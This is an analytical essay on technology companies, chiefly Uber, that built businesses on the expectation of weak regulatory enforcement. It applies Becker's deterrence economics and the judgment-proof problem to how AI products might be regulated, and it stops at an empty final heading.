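# Technology companies that bet on weak enforcement, and what their record means for regulating AI products

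## What it means to bet on weak enforcement

Some technology companies have built businesses that existing rules appeared to forbid, expecting officials to act late, weakly or not at all. An early example is the ride-hailing company Uber, then called UberCab, which began letting people in San Francisco summon a limousine by phone app in 2010. That October, a few months after it started, it received cease-and-desist letters, or formal demands to stop, from the city's transport agency and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses limousines across the state. VentureBeat reported that month that the agencies objected to Uber operating without a carrier permit, charging by the mile and collecting a fee at all. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and carried on. A Wall Street Journal interviewer later asked its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, whether the company had ever ceased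 or desisted, and he answered no to both, according to an excerpt Econlib published in January 2013. Kalanick said "we never went to court," reasoning that such a letter only states an agency's opinion and that the agency would have had to take Uber to court to stop it.

That is the simplest form of a "no teeth" strategy, which means building a business on the bet that nobody will enforce a rule soon enough or hard enough to matter. Both "no teeth" and "legal-risk-seeking" are descriptive labels, not established scholarly terms. A legal-risk-seeking company chooses a line of business partly because its legal risk keeps cautious rivals out or carries a large payoff if the law gives way. Investors can be legal-risk-seeking too. Chris Sacca, an early Uber backer, tweeted that the news of the two letters "excites" him. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, by the law professors Barry and Pollman (2016),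 quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on a lawyer's advice to him about bitcoin. The lawyer said that regulators would fight over who had authority, and that the investors' job was to "sneak through the fight."

Kalanick denied that Uber was breaking any rule. He argued that the city agency regulated taxis and that every limousine firm Uber worked with held a state licence. Such disputes are common, and they are one reason people confuse the no-teeth strategy with several similar strategies.

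### Lobbying, arbitrage, entrepreneurship and concealment

A company that lobbies usually obeys the current law while it tries to change it. Barry and Pollman describe most corporate lobbying in the United States as defensive. Carmakers fought tighter fuel-efficiency and emissions standards, but no car company was founded on a plan to repeal a ban on making cars. Banks gradually pushed against limits on where they could open branches, but their existing business was already legal and profitable.

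Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business to fall under a lighter rule or jurisdiction while taking the law as it stands. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, gives examples of two kinds. Facebook changed jurisdictions. Before the European Union's new privacy regulation took effect, it rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. The internet radio company Pandora changed categories by buying a conventional radio station to qualify for lower music royalties. Neither move depended on weak enforcement. Scholars have often called such moves "perfectly legal", but Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, wants them to stop using that description. Partnoy would also ask whether the people making the decision reasonably believed that their transaction deserved the lighter treatment.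 Legality is therefore not a clean test of what counts as arbitrage. A better test is whether the company profits from a gap between two rules and would lose that profit if a legislature closed the gap.

Barry and Pollman's term "regulatory entrepreneurship" means going into a business intending to change the law that governs it, and making that change a significant part of the plan. Tesla is their clearest example. Its founders decided early that they had to sell cars directly to customers, which many states prohibited, so the company could not fully succeed under existing law. The term applies to a line of business rather than a whole company. Google's search engine was plainly lawful when the company began developing self-driving cars, which needed states to open their roads. Barry and Pollman admit that whether a business qualifies is a matter of degree.

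Regulatory entrepreneurship overlaps with the no-teeth strategy but is not the same. A group called ResponsibleOhio spent more than $20 million on a failed ballot initiative that would have given its backers the exclusive right to grow recreational marijuana in Ohio. Its whole plan was to change the law, but it went to voters first and did not rely on officials holding back. A company can also bet on weak enforcement with no interest in reform, if it expects to earn enough before anyone acts. Uber combined several approaches. In Pollman's phrase, it chose to "arbitrage" employment law and to "entrepreneur" transport law. It had a credible argument that its drivers fitted the existing category of independent contractor. But taxi rules conflicted with its model nearly everywhere, and operating only in cities with favorable rules would have kept it from the global scale it wanted.

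A company that bets on weak enforcement can assume that officials will find out it is breaking the law but do little about it, and it often advertises. This differs from concealment, where the company expects officials not to find out. Uber did both. It concealed its activity with software called Greyball, which became public in 2017. Greyball identified officials who were posing as riders to gather evidence, showed them a fake version of the app and blocked them from booking.

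American corporate law gives directors a reason to claim they are unsure what the law requires. Courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but not to knowing violations of the law (Pollman, 2018, *Corporate Disobedience*). A company's public statement that the law is unclear is therefore weak evidence of what its managers privately believed. How well the limit on deference protects the public depends on where the company is incorporated. In Delaware, no contract can waive the obligation to obey the law, while Nevada and the Cayman Islands have effectively eliminated the duty of directors and officers to monitor for lawbreaking (*Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking*, 2026).

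### Why a promise not to enforce can be as good as repeal

A company that wants to change a law does not always need the legislature. Barry and Pollman argue that a regulator's credible commitment not to enforce a law is "functionally just as good" for the company as an amendment. The law affects the company's profit only so far as somebody acts on it.

In November 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2012) issued citations of $20,000 each to Uber, Lyft and SideCar for operating illegally. The following January the CPUC (2013) announced an agreement that let Uber operate while the commission wrote new rules. The agreement suspended both the cease-and-desist notice and the citation, according to The Next Web's *Uber enters an operating agreement with California regulators* (2013). Uber (2013) told its customers that California had cleared it to "continue and expand", although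 no statute had changed. In Virginia, after the motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible and hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with the drivers.

The word "credibly" matters because an agency that has only been silent can change its mind, as the CPUC could have during the two years when it appears to have done nothing about its first letter to Uber. A signed agreement gives investors something to plan on, but it is still narrower than repeal because it binds only the body that made it. The CPUC could not waive an injured passenger's claim or another authority's power to prosecute, and its promise was due to lapse once the new rules were ready.

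### No rule, a late rule or a cheap one

A company that bets on weak enforcement may be counting on any of three things, and each can go wrong in its own way.

A company may expect that no rule applies to it. It then works in a legal grey area, where existing law may or may not forbid what it does, often because the law predates the technology. Kalanick compared Uber to a travel website, a go-between that flies no planes, rather than to an airline. Barry and Pollman think that a motivated company can often create a grey area. However broad a statute is, the company can argue that its drafters were not thinking of a business that did not yet exist. Barry and Pollman write that whether this reading is correct is "not a first-order concern" when the company enters a market. The company loses this bet if a ruling goes against it, but the business can survive. In September 2013 the CPUC (2013)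 decided that Lyft, SideCar and UberX (Uber's service using drivers' own cars) were a type of passenger carrier, and then set rules under which they could keep operating.

A company may instead expect the rule to come late. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, applied this reasoning to the home-rental site Airbnb. Hotels would need time to react, and officials would need more time to debate, draft, pass and enforce a regulation. Airbnb would probably have established itself worldwide before they finished. By then it might have so many users that officials would find a ban politically risky. Uber sometimes lost money to grow, cutting fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by a quarter and making up the difference to drivers. When New York's mayor proposed limiting its growth in 2015, users sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the proposal failed. The city council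 capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, but Uber had gained three years of growth.

The usual remedy for late enforcement is prior approval, a rule that forbids an activity until a regulator grants a licence or permit. Any delay then hurts the company instead of the public. Taxi licensing already required prior approval, but Uber started without a taxi licence. Prior approval therefore works only if someone stops companies that operate without applying.

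Finally, a company may accept that a rule applies and that officials will act, but expect the penalty to be small. In Paris, Uber repeatedly paid its drivers' fines and kept advertising. Such a company considers the expected penalty, which is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. Increasing the size no longer deters a company that is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it has done. Many start-ups are close to that position. Wong observed that if the violation is not morally egregious, a start-up's officers risk little more than seeing the company "sued out of existence".

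### The tools of enforcement

A cease-and-desist letter is a warning, and a company can ignore it until somebody uses one of the tools below.

| Tool | What it does | Who can use it | How quickly it bites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Takes money as punishment | An agency, or a court at an agency's request | Usually months or years after the conduct; an appeal can postpone payment |
| Injunction | Orders a company to stop or change its conduct | A court, at the request of government lawyers or, in many cases, an injured party | Days or weeks for a temporary order, much longer for a permanent one |
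| Licence decision | Refuses, suspends or withdraws permission to operate | The agency that grants the licence | On the date the agency sets, unless the company can keep operating during an appeal |
| Disgorgement | Makes a company give up the profits of unlawful conduct | A court, usually at a public agency's request | At the end of a case, often years later |
| Private lawsuit | Makes a company compensate the people it harmed | Injured people, if the law gives them a private right of action (the right to sue without waiting for a public agency) | Often years, though a large claim can force an earlier settlement |
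| Criminal liability | Fines a company, or fines or imprisons individuals | Public prosecutors, as a rule | Slow to reach a verdict, but a charge affects the accused at once |

An injunction is the most direct threat to a company that is counting on delay. Napster, the music-sharing service, gave up trying to comply with a preliminary injunction and declared bankruptcy. In July 2014, when Lyft was about to launch in New York City, the state's attorney general asked for a temporary restraining order against it, alleging that the company had ignored warnings from three agencies.

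A fine puts more pressure on a company when the regulator can also suspend its licence. In January 2016 the CPUC (2016) fined an Uber subsidiary $7.6 million for failing to report required information fully and on time, and gave it 30 days to pay or face suspension of its California operating licence. Uber said it would pay while appealing (SFBay, 2016). Barry and Pollman valued the parent company at more than $60 billion at about that time, roughly eight thousand times the fine. The sum alone is unlikely to have worried anyone, but losing the licence would have closed the service across Uber's home state. London's transport authority acted on the licence without a fine, refusing to renew it in 2017 and citing Greyball among other failings. Uber won the licence back on appeal the next year, for a shorter term than normal and after accepting an independent board to oversee its British operations.

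Private parties can sue a company even after regulators have accepted it. Pollman describes an Australian class action in which more than a thousand taxi drivers sought $500 million from Uber for "conspiracy to act unlawfully". Officers can also be prosecuted, which undercuts Wong's assumption that they risk little, because a company can reimburse a driver's fine but cannot serve a prison sentence for a manager. Uber executives faced trial in Paris after the company kept running UberPop in defiance of a new transport law.

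### Why the question arises for AI

AI products make it easy to bet that rules will arrive late. A developer can release a chatbot or an image generator through a website and have millions of users within weeks, while a legislature may take a year or more to pass a rule and usually sets a later date for it to take effect. American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). But a federal statute could displace many of those laws at once through preemption, in which the law of a higher level of government overrides state or local law.

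Other rules have been delayed or narrowed before taking effect. The trade publication PYMNTS summarises an analysis by two writers at the law firm Jones Walker that found a pattern of delay, rollback or reconsideration in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom during 2025 and early 2026. Its main example was Colorado, where lawmakers proposed replacing a comprehensive AI law with a narrower one. The proposal removed mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments but kept duties of disclosure, notice and human review. A company that had expected the original rules never to arrive in full would have been right about the programmes and assessments. Releasing a product before a rule takes effect does not violate that rule, and a fast launch is not in itself evidence that a company is betting on weak enforcement.

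The claim that no rule applies is much weaker for AI, because older laws seldom depend on the technology. Consumer law forbids deceptive claims about a chatbot, as it does for any other product. Copyright law governs the copying of books and pictures to train a model, though companies and authors dispute what it permits. Software that diagnoses or prescribes can fall under the laws on medical devices and medical practice. Privacy regulators have already applied existing law to AI products. According to the newsletter techieray, a secondary source, a privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that X Corp. and xAI had violated privacy law with the Grok chatbot and sexualised deepfakes, and Italy's data protection authority fined the companion-chatbot company Character.AI in July 2026 over child privacy. Character.AI had opened its service to the public in 2022.

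## Economic theory: when breaking a rule pays

A company that bets on weak enforcement weighs what it can earn by breaking a rule against what it expects to pay. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, worked out the standard economic description of that choice for crime in general. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and money. In this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences, so it extends easily to a company operating without a permit.

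### The deterrence condition

In its simplest form, the condition is that a penalty deters only if

p × f > g

where p is the probability that the company pays a penalty, f is the size of the penalty and g is the gain from breaking the rule. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. A company with a 10% chance of paying a $1 million fine profits on average from any violation worth more than $100,000.

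This form fits a company that cares only about average results. Becker used a more general version that allows for attitudes to risk:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the offender's income from the offence, and U converts money into utility, or satisfaction. The offender goes ahead if the result is higher than the utility of the best lawful alternative. A 30% chance of a $400 million fine and a 60% chance of a $200 million fine both carry an expected penalty of $120 million, but the first deters an offender who dislikes risk more, and the second deters one who enjoys risk more.

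People with experience of the courts commonly believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Becker inferred from this that offenders must, on balance, like risk, and cited two early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that fitted this view. Those crimes included robbery and burglary, so the studies are weak evidence about companies. A company might respond more to probability for a simpler reason, which is that when it is caught, it often loses the gain as well as paying a fine. More frequent enforcement makes both losses more likely, while a bigger fine increases only one of them.

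*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using India's data protection law, and it adds the damage to a company's reputation to the fine. In its illustration, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion rupees and the reputational loss is 1 billion. The company has a 15% chance of suffering a data breach that the regulator then detects and punishes, so its expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Compliance would be cheaper at any probability above 2.9%. Fines of this size are already large enough, so the outcome depends on whether the regulator has the staff to find violations.

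The reputational loss is an assumption, but leaving it out raises the threshold only to 4%. A bigger limitation is that the company in this illustration gains only the compliance costs it avoids. When the rule forbids the business itself, the gain is everything the business earns.

### A worked example

Suppose that breaking a rule earns a company $30 million a year for four years, or $120 million in total, and that the company has a 30% chance of paying a penalty at the end. To deter it, a fine must exceed $120 million ÷ 0.3, or $400 million. Disgorgement alone would not deter the company, because an order to give up all $120 million would cost it $36 million on average and leave it $84 million ahead.

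Each extra year before anyone acts adds $30 million to the gain and therefore $100 million to the fine needed. These figures ignore discounting, which gives less weight to money paid or received later. Discounting would raise the required fine further, because the company earns the profits before it pays the penalty.

Becker's analysis implies that, if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy for an agency is to catch very few of them and impose very large fines on those few. This is because detecting and proving violations costs public money, while a fine transfers money from the offender to the public. In the example, an agency could cut the probability of catching an offender from 0.3 to 0.03 and raise the fine to just over $4 billion. Becker mentions the objection that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is so severe. A more basic objection is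 that start-ups could not pay a $4 billion fine.

### Companies that cannot pay

Suppose the company has spent its gains on discounts and advertising and has $60 million in assets left. It can lose at most $60 million, however large the fine, so its expected loss cannot exceed 0.3 × $60 million, or $18 million, which is too little to deter it.

Once the company has spent the $120 million, the owners' gain is whatever the money bought, such as a large customer base. A ruinous fine could destroy that too, but it would still fail to deter them. If the customer base is worth $120 million, the owners have a 0.7 chance of keeping it, which is worth $84 million on average, against an expected loss of $18 million in other assets.

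Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the general argument for accidents. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as a liability of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. Shavell argued that companies with too few assets to cover the harm they could cause both take up dangerous activities too readily and spend too little on safety once they have started.

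How much care a company with few assets takes depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, and Shavell showed that one with very few assets takes no care. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. Even a fairly poor company then has a strong reason to be careful, because proper care removes its liability entirely instead of just making an accident less likely.

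Scholars had used "judgment proof" (unable to pay) and "disappearing defendant" (not caught) as synonyms, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, proposed distinguishing them. The distinction matters for policy because hiring more inspectors helps catch violators but doesn't make them able to pay. Even if the agency in the example were certain to catch the company, it could take only $60 million, though the company had gained $120 million.

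Shavell considered several remedies, all of them imperfect:

- **Compulsory insurance** makes a company pay for expected harm through its premiums. It works well if the insurer can check how careful the company is. If not, it can backfire. An electricity company with $200 million of its own at stake might pay for extra inspections, but skip them once it has a $1 billion policy.
- **Minimum assets** keep out companies that could not pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that they can also keep out companies that ought to operate. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage in a bad accident but only $100,000 on average. Its owner may be willing to cover the average cost without having millions in the bank.
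- **Liability for others**, such as a parent company or shareholders, helps if they have assets and can control what the company does.
- **Safety rules that apply before a company starts** do not depend on its assets, but officials have to know what to require.
- **Criminal penalties**, especially prison, can deter people who have no money to lose. They are expensive for society to impose.

Insurance suits accidents better than deliberate violations. As Shavell noted, courts may refuse to enforce insurance for conduct contrary to public policy, so a company could not count on insurance to cover fines for knowingly operating without a licence. Bankruptcy, which Character.AI announced in October 2026, shows the people suing a company the limit on what it can pay.

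### Stopping the conduct, and changing the law

An injunction limits the company's gain instead of raising the penalty. If a court stops the company after six months, the gain is only $15 million. With a 0.3 chance of a penalty, a fine above $50 million is then enough to deter, and the company with $60 million can pay that. But the court has to act quickly, because fines can deter this company only while its gain is below $18 million, which it passes after about seven months.

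The injunction must also be likely. If the company thinks it has an even chance of avoiding one and operating for the full four years, its expected gain is $67.5 million, and the required fine rises to $225 million.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the law changes in the company's favour, letting it earn another $150 million lawfully and cancelling any penalty for past violations, much as California's regulator suspended Uber's citation when the two reached an agreement. The expected gain over the full period rises from $120 million to $150 million. The chance of a penalty falls from 0.3 to 0.24, because the company can be penalised only if the law stays the same, which has an 80% chance. Together, these two changes raise the required fine from $400 million to $625 million.

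| Situation | Expected gain | Fine needed to deter | Can a company with $60 million pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years of operation | $120 million | Above $400 million | No |
| Injunction after six months | $15 million | Above $50 million | Yes |
| Four years, with a 20% chance of a favourable law | $150 million | Above $625 million | No |
| Injunction after six months, with the same 20% chance | $45 million | Above $187.5 million | No |

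The last row shows how easily deterrence fails once a company hopes to change the law. With an injunction after six months, fines cannot deter this company if the chance of a favourable law is above about 1.8%. That figure depends on the invented $150 million prize and on counting the whole prize as a reward for breaking the rule. If a rival could obey the old law until it changed and then enter the market on equal terms, breaking the rule would have gained the company only a head start.

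An injunction probably also reduces the chance of a new law, because a company that cannot operate stops gaining users who might persuade politicians to help it.

### Why venture investors accept the risk

Venture capital funds invest in many young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses on the rest. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies with serious legal problems. Each has a 10% chance of making the fund's stake worth $100 million and a 90% chance of closing because of penalties. On average, two succeed and the fund turns $100 million into $200 million.

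Doubling the fines would not change the fund's decision. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment but do not owe the company's debts, and the fund has already written off its whole stake in each failure. It would lose money only if the chance of success fell below 5%. The fund therefore behaves like Becker's risk-loving offender, responding to the probability of a penalty and hardly at all to its size, even if its managers have no taste for risk.

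Barry and Pollman describe investors who accept that a company may fail for many reasons, including legal trouble, and who value growth above profit. Uber reportedly had operating losses of $470 million on revenue of $410 million despite its very high valuation. Airbnb forecast a loss of $150 million for 2015 at a valuation of about $25 billion. Penalties based on profit are weak against such companies because a court cannot take profits that a company has not made, even though its early investors may have become rich on paper.

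A portfolio protects investors only if its companies do not all fail for the same reason. Napster, and later Grokster, Kazaa and Limewire, were in the same business and ran into trouble with copyright law, so a fund that had backed all four would have taken the same legal risk with each. Founders have less protection than funds because they usually have only one company, though many expect to be able to start another.

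### Which businesses and which laws

Some businesses have a much better chance than others of changing the law. Barry and Pollman identify the conditions that improve that chance, starting with three features of the business.

The company must be able to add users quickly and cheaply. A software company can do this, but an advertising agency can't, because it has to do new work for every client. The company must also reach its users and move them to act. Frequent contact helps, and so does knowing where users live, because legislators listen most to their own voters. Finally, the product needs broad appeal. Barry and Pollman cite research finding that American policy is hard to change, and that it is most likely to change when people with high incomes want it to. But they think that sympathetic stories from people with modest incomes help too, which is why Uber put its drivers in its advertisements.

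A company also needs enough money to keep fighting for years. Some companies that connect buyers with sellers struggle to earn it because their users can bypass them. A customer who finds a good hairdresser through an app can book the next haircut directly. Uber is harder to bypass because passengers want whichever driver is nearest.

Whether breaking a rule is profitable depends partly on the type of penalty. A company can absorb small civil fines, as Uber did in Paris, but not a prison sentence for its executives. Transferring money without a licence is a felony in some American states, which Barry and Pollman say made mobile payment companies more cautious.

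Local and state rules are easier to change than national ones. Politics costs less at that level. Two months before New York City's 2013 mayoral election, the candidates had raised about $35 million between them, while the 2012 federal elections cost about $7 billion. A company can also choose which local governments to confront first. When Portland, Oregon, resisted Uber, the company opened in neighbouring towns and used its presence there to pressure the city. That tactic would be much less useful against a national government.

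Elected officials are more sensitive to a large group of angry users than judges are, especially judges appointed for life. Many of the best-known failures were companies that fought national laws in federal courts. Some companies did win there, such as the makers of video recorders, who won a copyright case in the US Supreme Court in 1984.

Barry and Pollman built this list from prominent companies. It plausibly explains why those companies won or lost, but not how often popular, well-funded companies fail. The list has mixed implications for AI. A chatbot with millions of users easily meets the business conditions, but a copyright claim against its developer rests on national law and is decided by judges whom users cannot vote out.

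### When companies play governments against each other

So far the probability of a penalty has been a fixed number. In practice a government chooses how hard to enforce its rules, and a company can influence that choice. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game with up to four moves:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, the company decides whether to comply or evade.
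3. If the company evades, the government decides whether to step up enforcement or tolerate the evasion.
4. The company may then leave the market.

Before it acts, the company has to predict how the government will respond. If it expects the government to tolerate evasion, it has little reason to comply. If it expects tougher enforcement, such as an extension of the law to conduct abroad, compliance may be cheaper. The government has to predict the company's response too, because a crackdown could drive out a product that its citizens want. Google and Meta left China instead of complying with its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

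In the worked example, if the company's threat to leave the market led officials to enforce the rule half as often, the probability of a penalty would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and the fine needed to deter a violation would double to $800 million. The threat is believable only if compliance would cost the company more than the market is worth to it.

When several countries are involved, companies can move to places with lighter rules, or tell each government that its neighbour is offering better terms. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds that companies may also respond to stricter AI rules by moving a function to another organisation or passing the risk to their customers. It treats these as rational responses. Companies can do any of these things without breaking a rule, so regulators could see full compliance while the harm continues elsewhere.

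Governments can respond by coordinating, but *AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) argues that this involves a difficult trade-off. If countries tolerate differences between their rules, companies will exploit the gaps. If each country insists on its own rules, companies may have to build a separate product for every market or abandon some markets. Harmonised rules would avoid both problems, but governments have different interests and want to lead in AI. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expected countries to go their own way on the most important matters and cooperate on some others. They pointed to the January 2025 executive order that withdrew several American AI safety measures, which they saw as an invitation to companies to move to the United States.

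The model explains well why a government might knowingly tolerate evasion, but it does not estimate how often that happens. The paper supports the model with examples, some of which are contentious, including the claim that technology companies have captured Ireland's privacy regulator.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The most obvious omission from the simple condition is damage to reputation, which does not affect every company equally. Barry and Pollman suggest that established companies avoid legal grey areas partly because they fear bad press. A start-up has less reputation to lose and may even benefit from the attention. When the record industry sued Napster, the publicity brought Napster more users. Bad publicity may therefore deter already cautious companies the most.

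Customers can be stricter than regulators. A hospital or bank may refuse to buy software unless the supplier can show that it follows the law, and the supplier then loses the sale even if no agency investigates. Because that loss is certain, it deters more than a possible fine of the same size. If the chance of a penalty is 0.3, losing $1 in sales deters as much as adding $3.33 to the fine. This deterrent is weaker for products sold directly to the public, whose users may not know what the law requires or may prefer a cheaper service that breaks it.

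Whether a fine deters founders depends on how likely they think a penalty is, and they may guess badly. If the true probability in the worked example is 0.3 but the founder believes it is 0.1, the fine must exceed $1.2 billion instead of $400 million to deter the founder. Barry and Pollman describe a start-up culture that is optimistic about upheaval and convinced that money and engineering can solve most problems. Founders in that culture may well underestimate legal risk, especially if they have heard more about Uber than about the companies that courts shut down. A founder who overestimates the risk, on the other hand, may abandon a lawful idea.

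Heavy penalties make that second mistake more costly. Suppose a company believes its product is lawful but sees a 5% chance that a court will disagree and impose the $625 million fine from the table. Its expected penalty is about $31 million, so it would drop a useful product that would earn less than that. A company with $60 million in assets can lose no more than those assets, so its expected loss from the same fine is only $3 million, and it may go ahead. Very large fines can thus drive out careful companies that can pay them and leave the market to companies that can't.

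Some violations are not worth preventing. Becker wanted to minimise the total loss from offences and enforcement, and he counted the offender's gain against the harm. Some rules mainly protect existing businesses. New York City added only about 1,000 taxi licences in 75 years, while Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four. Barry and Pollman see value in challenges to such rules, but warn that the same company may also push for weaker insurance requirements or background checks. A fine large enough to stop the company altogether would also end the useful challenge, whereas an injunction could require the insurance and the checks while leaving the cars on the road.

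## Company documents and court records: what firms knew and intended

Companies seldom write down that they expect nobody to enforce a rule, and outsiders rarely see it when they do. The documents that do become public come from leaks, from lawsuits that force a company to hand over e-mails, and from plea agreements in which a company admits facts to a prosecutor. They are the best evidence of what managers knew and intended, because most of the writers did not expect the public to read them.

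Company documents and court records cannot show how common it is for firms to bet on weak enforcement. A company's messages become public only if somebody sues it, prosecutes it or leaks them. Pollman, who has studied failed start-ups, said in a 2023 interview with The Regulatory Review, *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, that companies backed by venture capital fail at high rates but rarely go through formal bankruptcy. So a start-up that broke a rule, ran out of money and closed probably left no public record, and one that dropped its idea after reading the rule probably left none either.

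Even in a single case, the public sees only some of a company's records. Opposing lawyers quote the most damaging lines from thousands of messages, while legal privilege usually keeps the company's legal advice out of evidence. A reader may see a manager's joke about breaking the law and never learn that a lawyer had told them the business was legal.

### Uber's policy of "tacit approval"

In April 2013, three months after California's regulator agreed to suspend its citation against Uber, Kalanick posted a policy paper, *Principled Innovation* (2013), on the company's website. It dealt with Lyft and SideCar, whose drivers carried passengers in their own cars without commercial licences. Uber called this approach "quite aggressive" and wrote that its rivals were betting that regulators would mostly be "unable to act or enforce in time", before the services had won a critical mass of consumer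 support. The bet Uber attributed to its rivals is close to a definition of the no-teeth strategy.

Uber then publicly announced when it would follow its competitors. If a competitor operated in a city for 30 days without direct enforcement against its drivers, Uber would treat the regulator's silence as "tacit approval" and start its own service. If officials took clear and consistent action within the 30 days, Uber would stay out. The Next Web's *Uber stands up to resistant ridesharing regulators* (2013) reported the policy the same day.

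No regulator had agreed to this test, and 30 days is a very short time for a public agency. The California commission had taken two years to go from its first letter to its first fine. But the paper is also evidence that early enforcement could have worked, because by Uber's own account, a month of firm action against the first company to arrive would have kept the second one away.

In the paper, Uber promised insurance of at least $1 million per incident and background checks stricter than local rules required, so the paper doesn't show that Uber disregarded the purpose of the rules. Later, however, former public officials working for Uber asked governments to relax background checks on drivers, according to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists that examined leaked company records.

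Once Uber was operating, it did not always withdraw when officials acted against it. It kept UberPop running in France after a new law made the service illegal, and it paid its drivers' fines. It also promised drivers support in advance. Barry and Pollman quote the general manager of Uber France telling them that if they were fined, they should "come to us and we'll support you". He wanted drivers to feel as confident as the company did about its reading of the law. A fine that might have deterred an individual driver thus became a business expense for a company with billions of dollars.

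In June 2016 a Paris criminal court fined Uber €800,000 and two of its executives €30,000 and €20,000, suspending half of each fine. The prosecution did not end the Uber career of one of the two, Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, who was running the company's food delivery business when ICIJ published its findings in 2022.

### Turning riders into campaigners

Uber's campaign against New York's proposed cap in 2015 is well documented because most of it took place in public. Barry and Pollman describe a button that Uber added to its app and named after the mayor, Bill de Blasio. Users who pressed it saw a predicted wait of 25 minutes, purportedly what they would face under his proposal, and then a petition to sign. Uber also gave free rides to passengers who would attend a protest at city hall, and offered T-shirts and sandwiches to passers-by who joined.

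The app consistently showed the 25-minute figure, so it was an advertisement rather than a forecast. The officials who received the riders' e-mails could not easily tell how many senders opposed the cap itself and how many were reacting to that figure.

Uber had mobilised its riders elsewhere. When the Illinois legislature passed a restrictive bill, Uber used its app to ask riders to petition the governor for a veto, and 25,000 people signed within an hour. The governor vetoed the bill. Uber reported that nearly half a million riders had signed its petitions across the country. David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign before joining Uber, compared the company's customers to campaign volunteers.

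None of this was unlawful, and many of the riders surely meant what they signed. But these campaigns show that Uber planned for the political risk officials faced in enforcing the rules, and deliberately increased that risk when they were about to act.

### The Uber Files

The leaked Uber records, which *The Guardian* obtained and shared with ICIJ and other news organisations in 2022, cover 2013 to 2017. According to *The Guardian*'s report, as reposted by Portside, the leak contains 124,000 documents, including more than 83,000 e-mails and messages. Mark MacGann, Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe for part of that period, later said that he was the source. His own messages are among the most quoted, and he had been in a pay dispute with the company, so he was not a neutral source. The messages are still first-hand evidence of what executives told one another.

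"We're just fucking illegal," wrote Nairi Hourdajian, then Uber's head of global communications, as officials in Thailand and India tried to shut the service down. Another executive joked that Uber's staff had become "pirates". Internal e-mails often referred to the company's "other than legal status", according to The Drive. These remarks show that senior people believed Uber was breaking the law in at least some countries. They are weaker evidence of what those people believed about cities such as San Francisco, where Uber had a serious argument that the rules did not apply to it.

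MacGann's advice on Poland comes closer to showing a plan. In 2014 Bartek Kwiatkowski, a consultant preparing Uber's Polish launch, asked him for guidance. MacGann answered that there were no case studies, because Uber simply launched and a regulatory and legal storm followed. Kwiatkowski told ICIJ that the team had held "extensive discussions" about a Polish law that was poorly suited to ride-hailing by phone. Even so, the company's usual practice was to launch first.

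Other records describe Uber's efforts to keep officials from gathering evidence. The company's Greyball tool was already public knowledge, but ICIJ found that Uber had shown officials false versions of the app, with phantom cars, in the Netherlands, Belgium, Russia, Bulgaria, Denmark, Spain and other countries. Staff also discussed blocking the app around Danish police stations.

Uber also had a "kill switch" that cut an office's computers off from the company's servers during a raid. It used the switch in France, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, India and Hungary. When police arrived at the Amsterdam headquarters, Kalanick wrote, "Please hit the kill switch ASAP."

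Greyball and the kill switch both reduced the probability of a penalty, which is one term in the deterrence condition. They are better evidence of intent than a joke in a chat, because a company has to build such a system, decide when to use it and pay people to run it.

Kalanick's spokeswoman disputed this reading. She said that the protocols protected intellectual property and riders' privacy, that they deleted no data, and that Uber's legal and regulatory departments had approved them. She also said that Kalanick had never authorised anything that would obstruct justice in any country, and questioned whether many of the documents were authentic. Uber's own spokeswoman, Jill Hazelbaker, instead acknowledged "mistakes" and said that the company had not used a kill switch to thwart regulators since 2017.

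Lobbying was another way to make enforcement less likely. Uber proposed a budget of $90 million for lobbying and related work in 2016, more than ten times the fine that California imposed on its subsidiary that January. In October 2015, after authorities partly suspended Uber's service in Marseille, an Uber lobbyist asked Emmanuel Macron, then a minister, for help. Within hours, the authorities said they would revise the order. Uber denied receiving special treatment, and the timing alone does not prove that Macron caused the change.

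According to the leaked records, the former European commissioner Neelie Kroes pressed members of the Dutch government "to force regulator and police to back off" during an investigation of Uber. At the time, ethics rules for former commissioners still restricted her lobbying. Kroes said that she had no formal or informal role at Uber until those restrictions ended.

### What became of Uber and Kalanick

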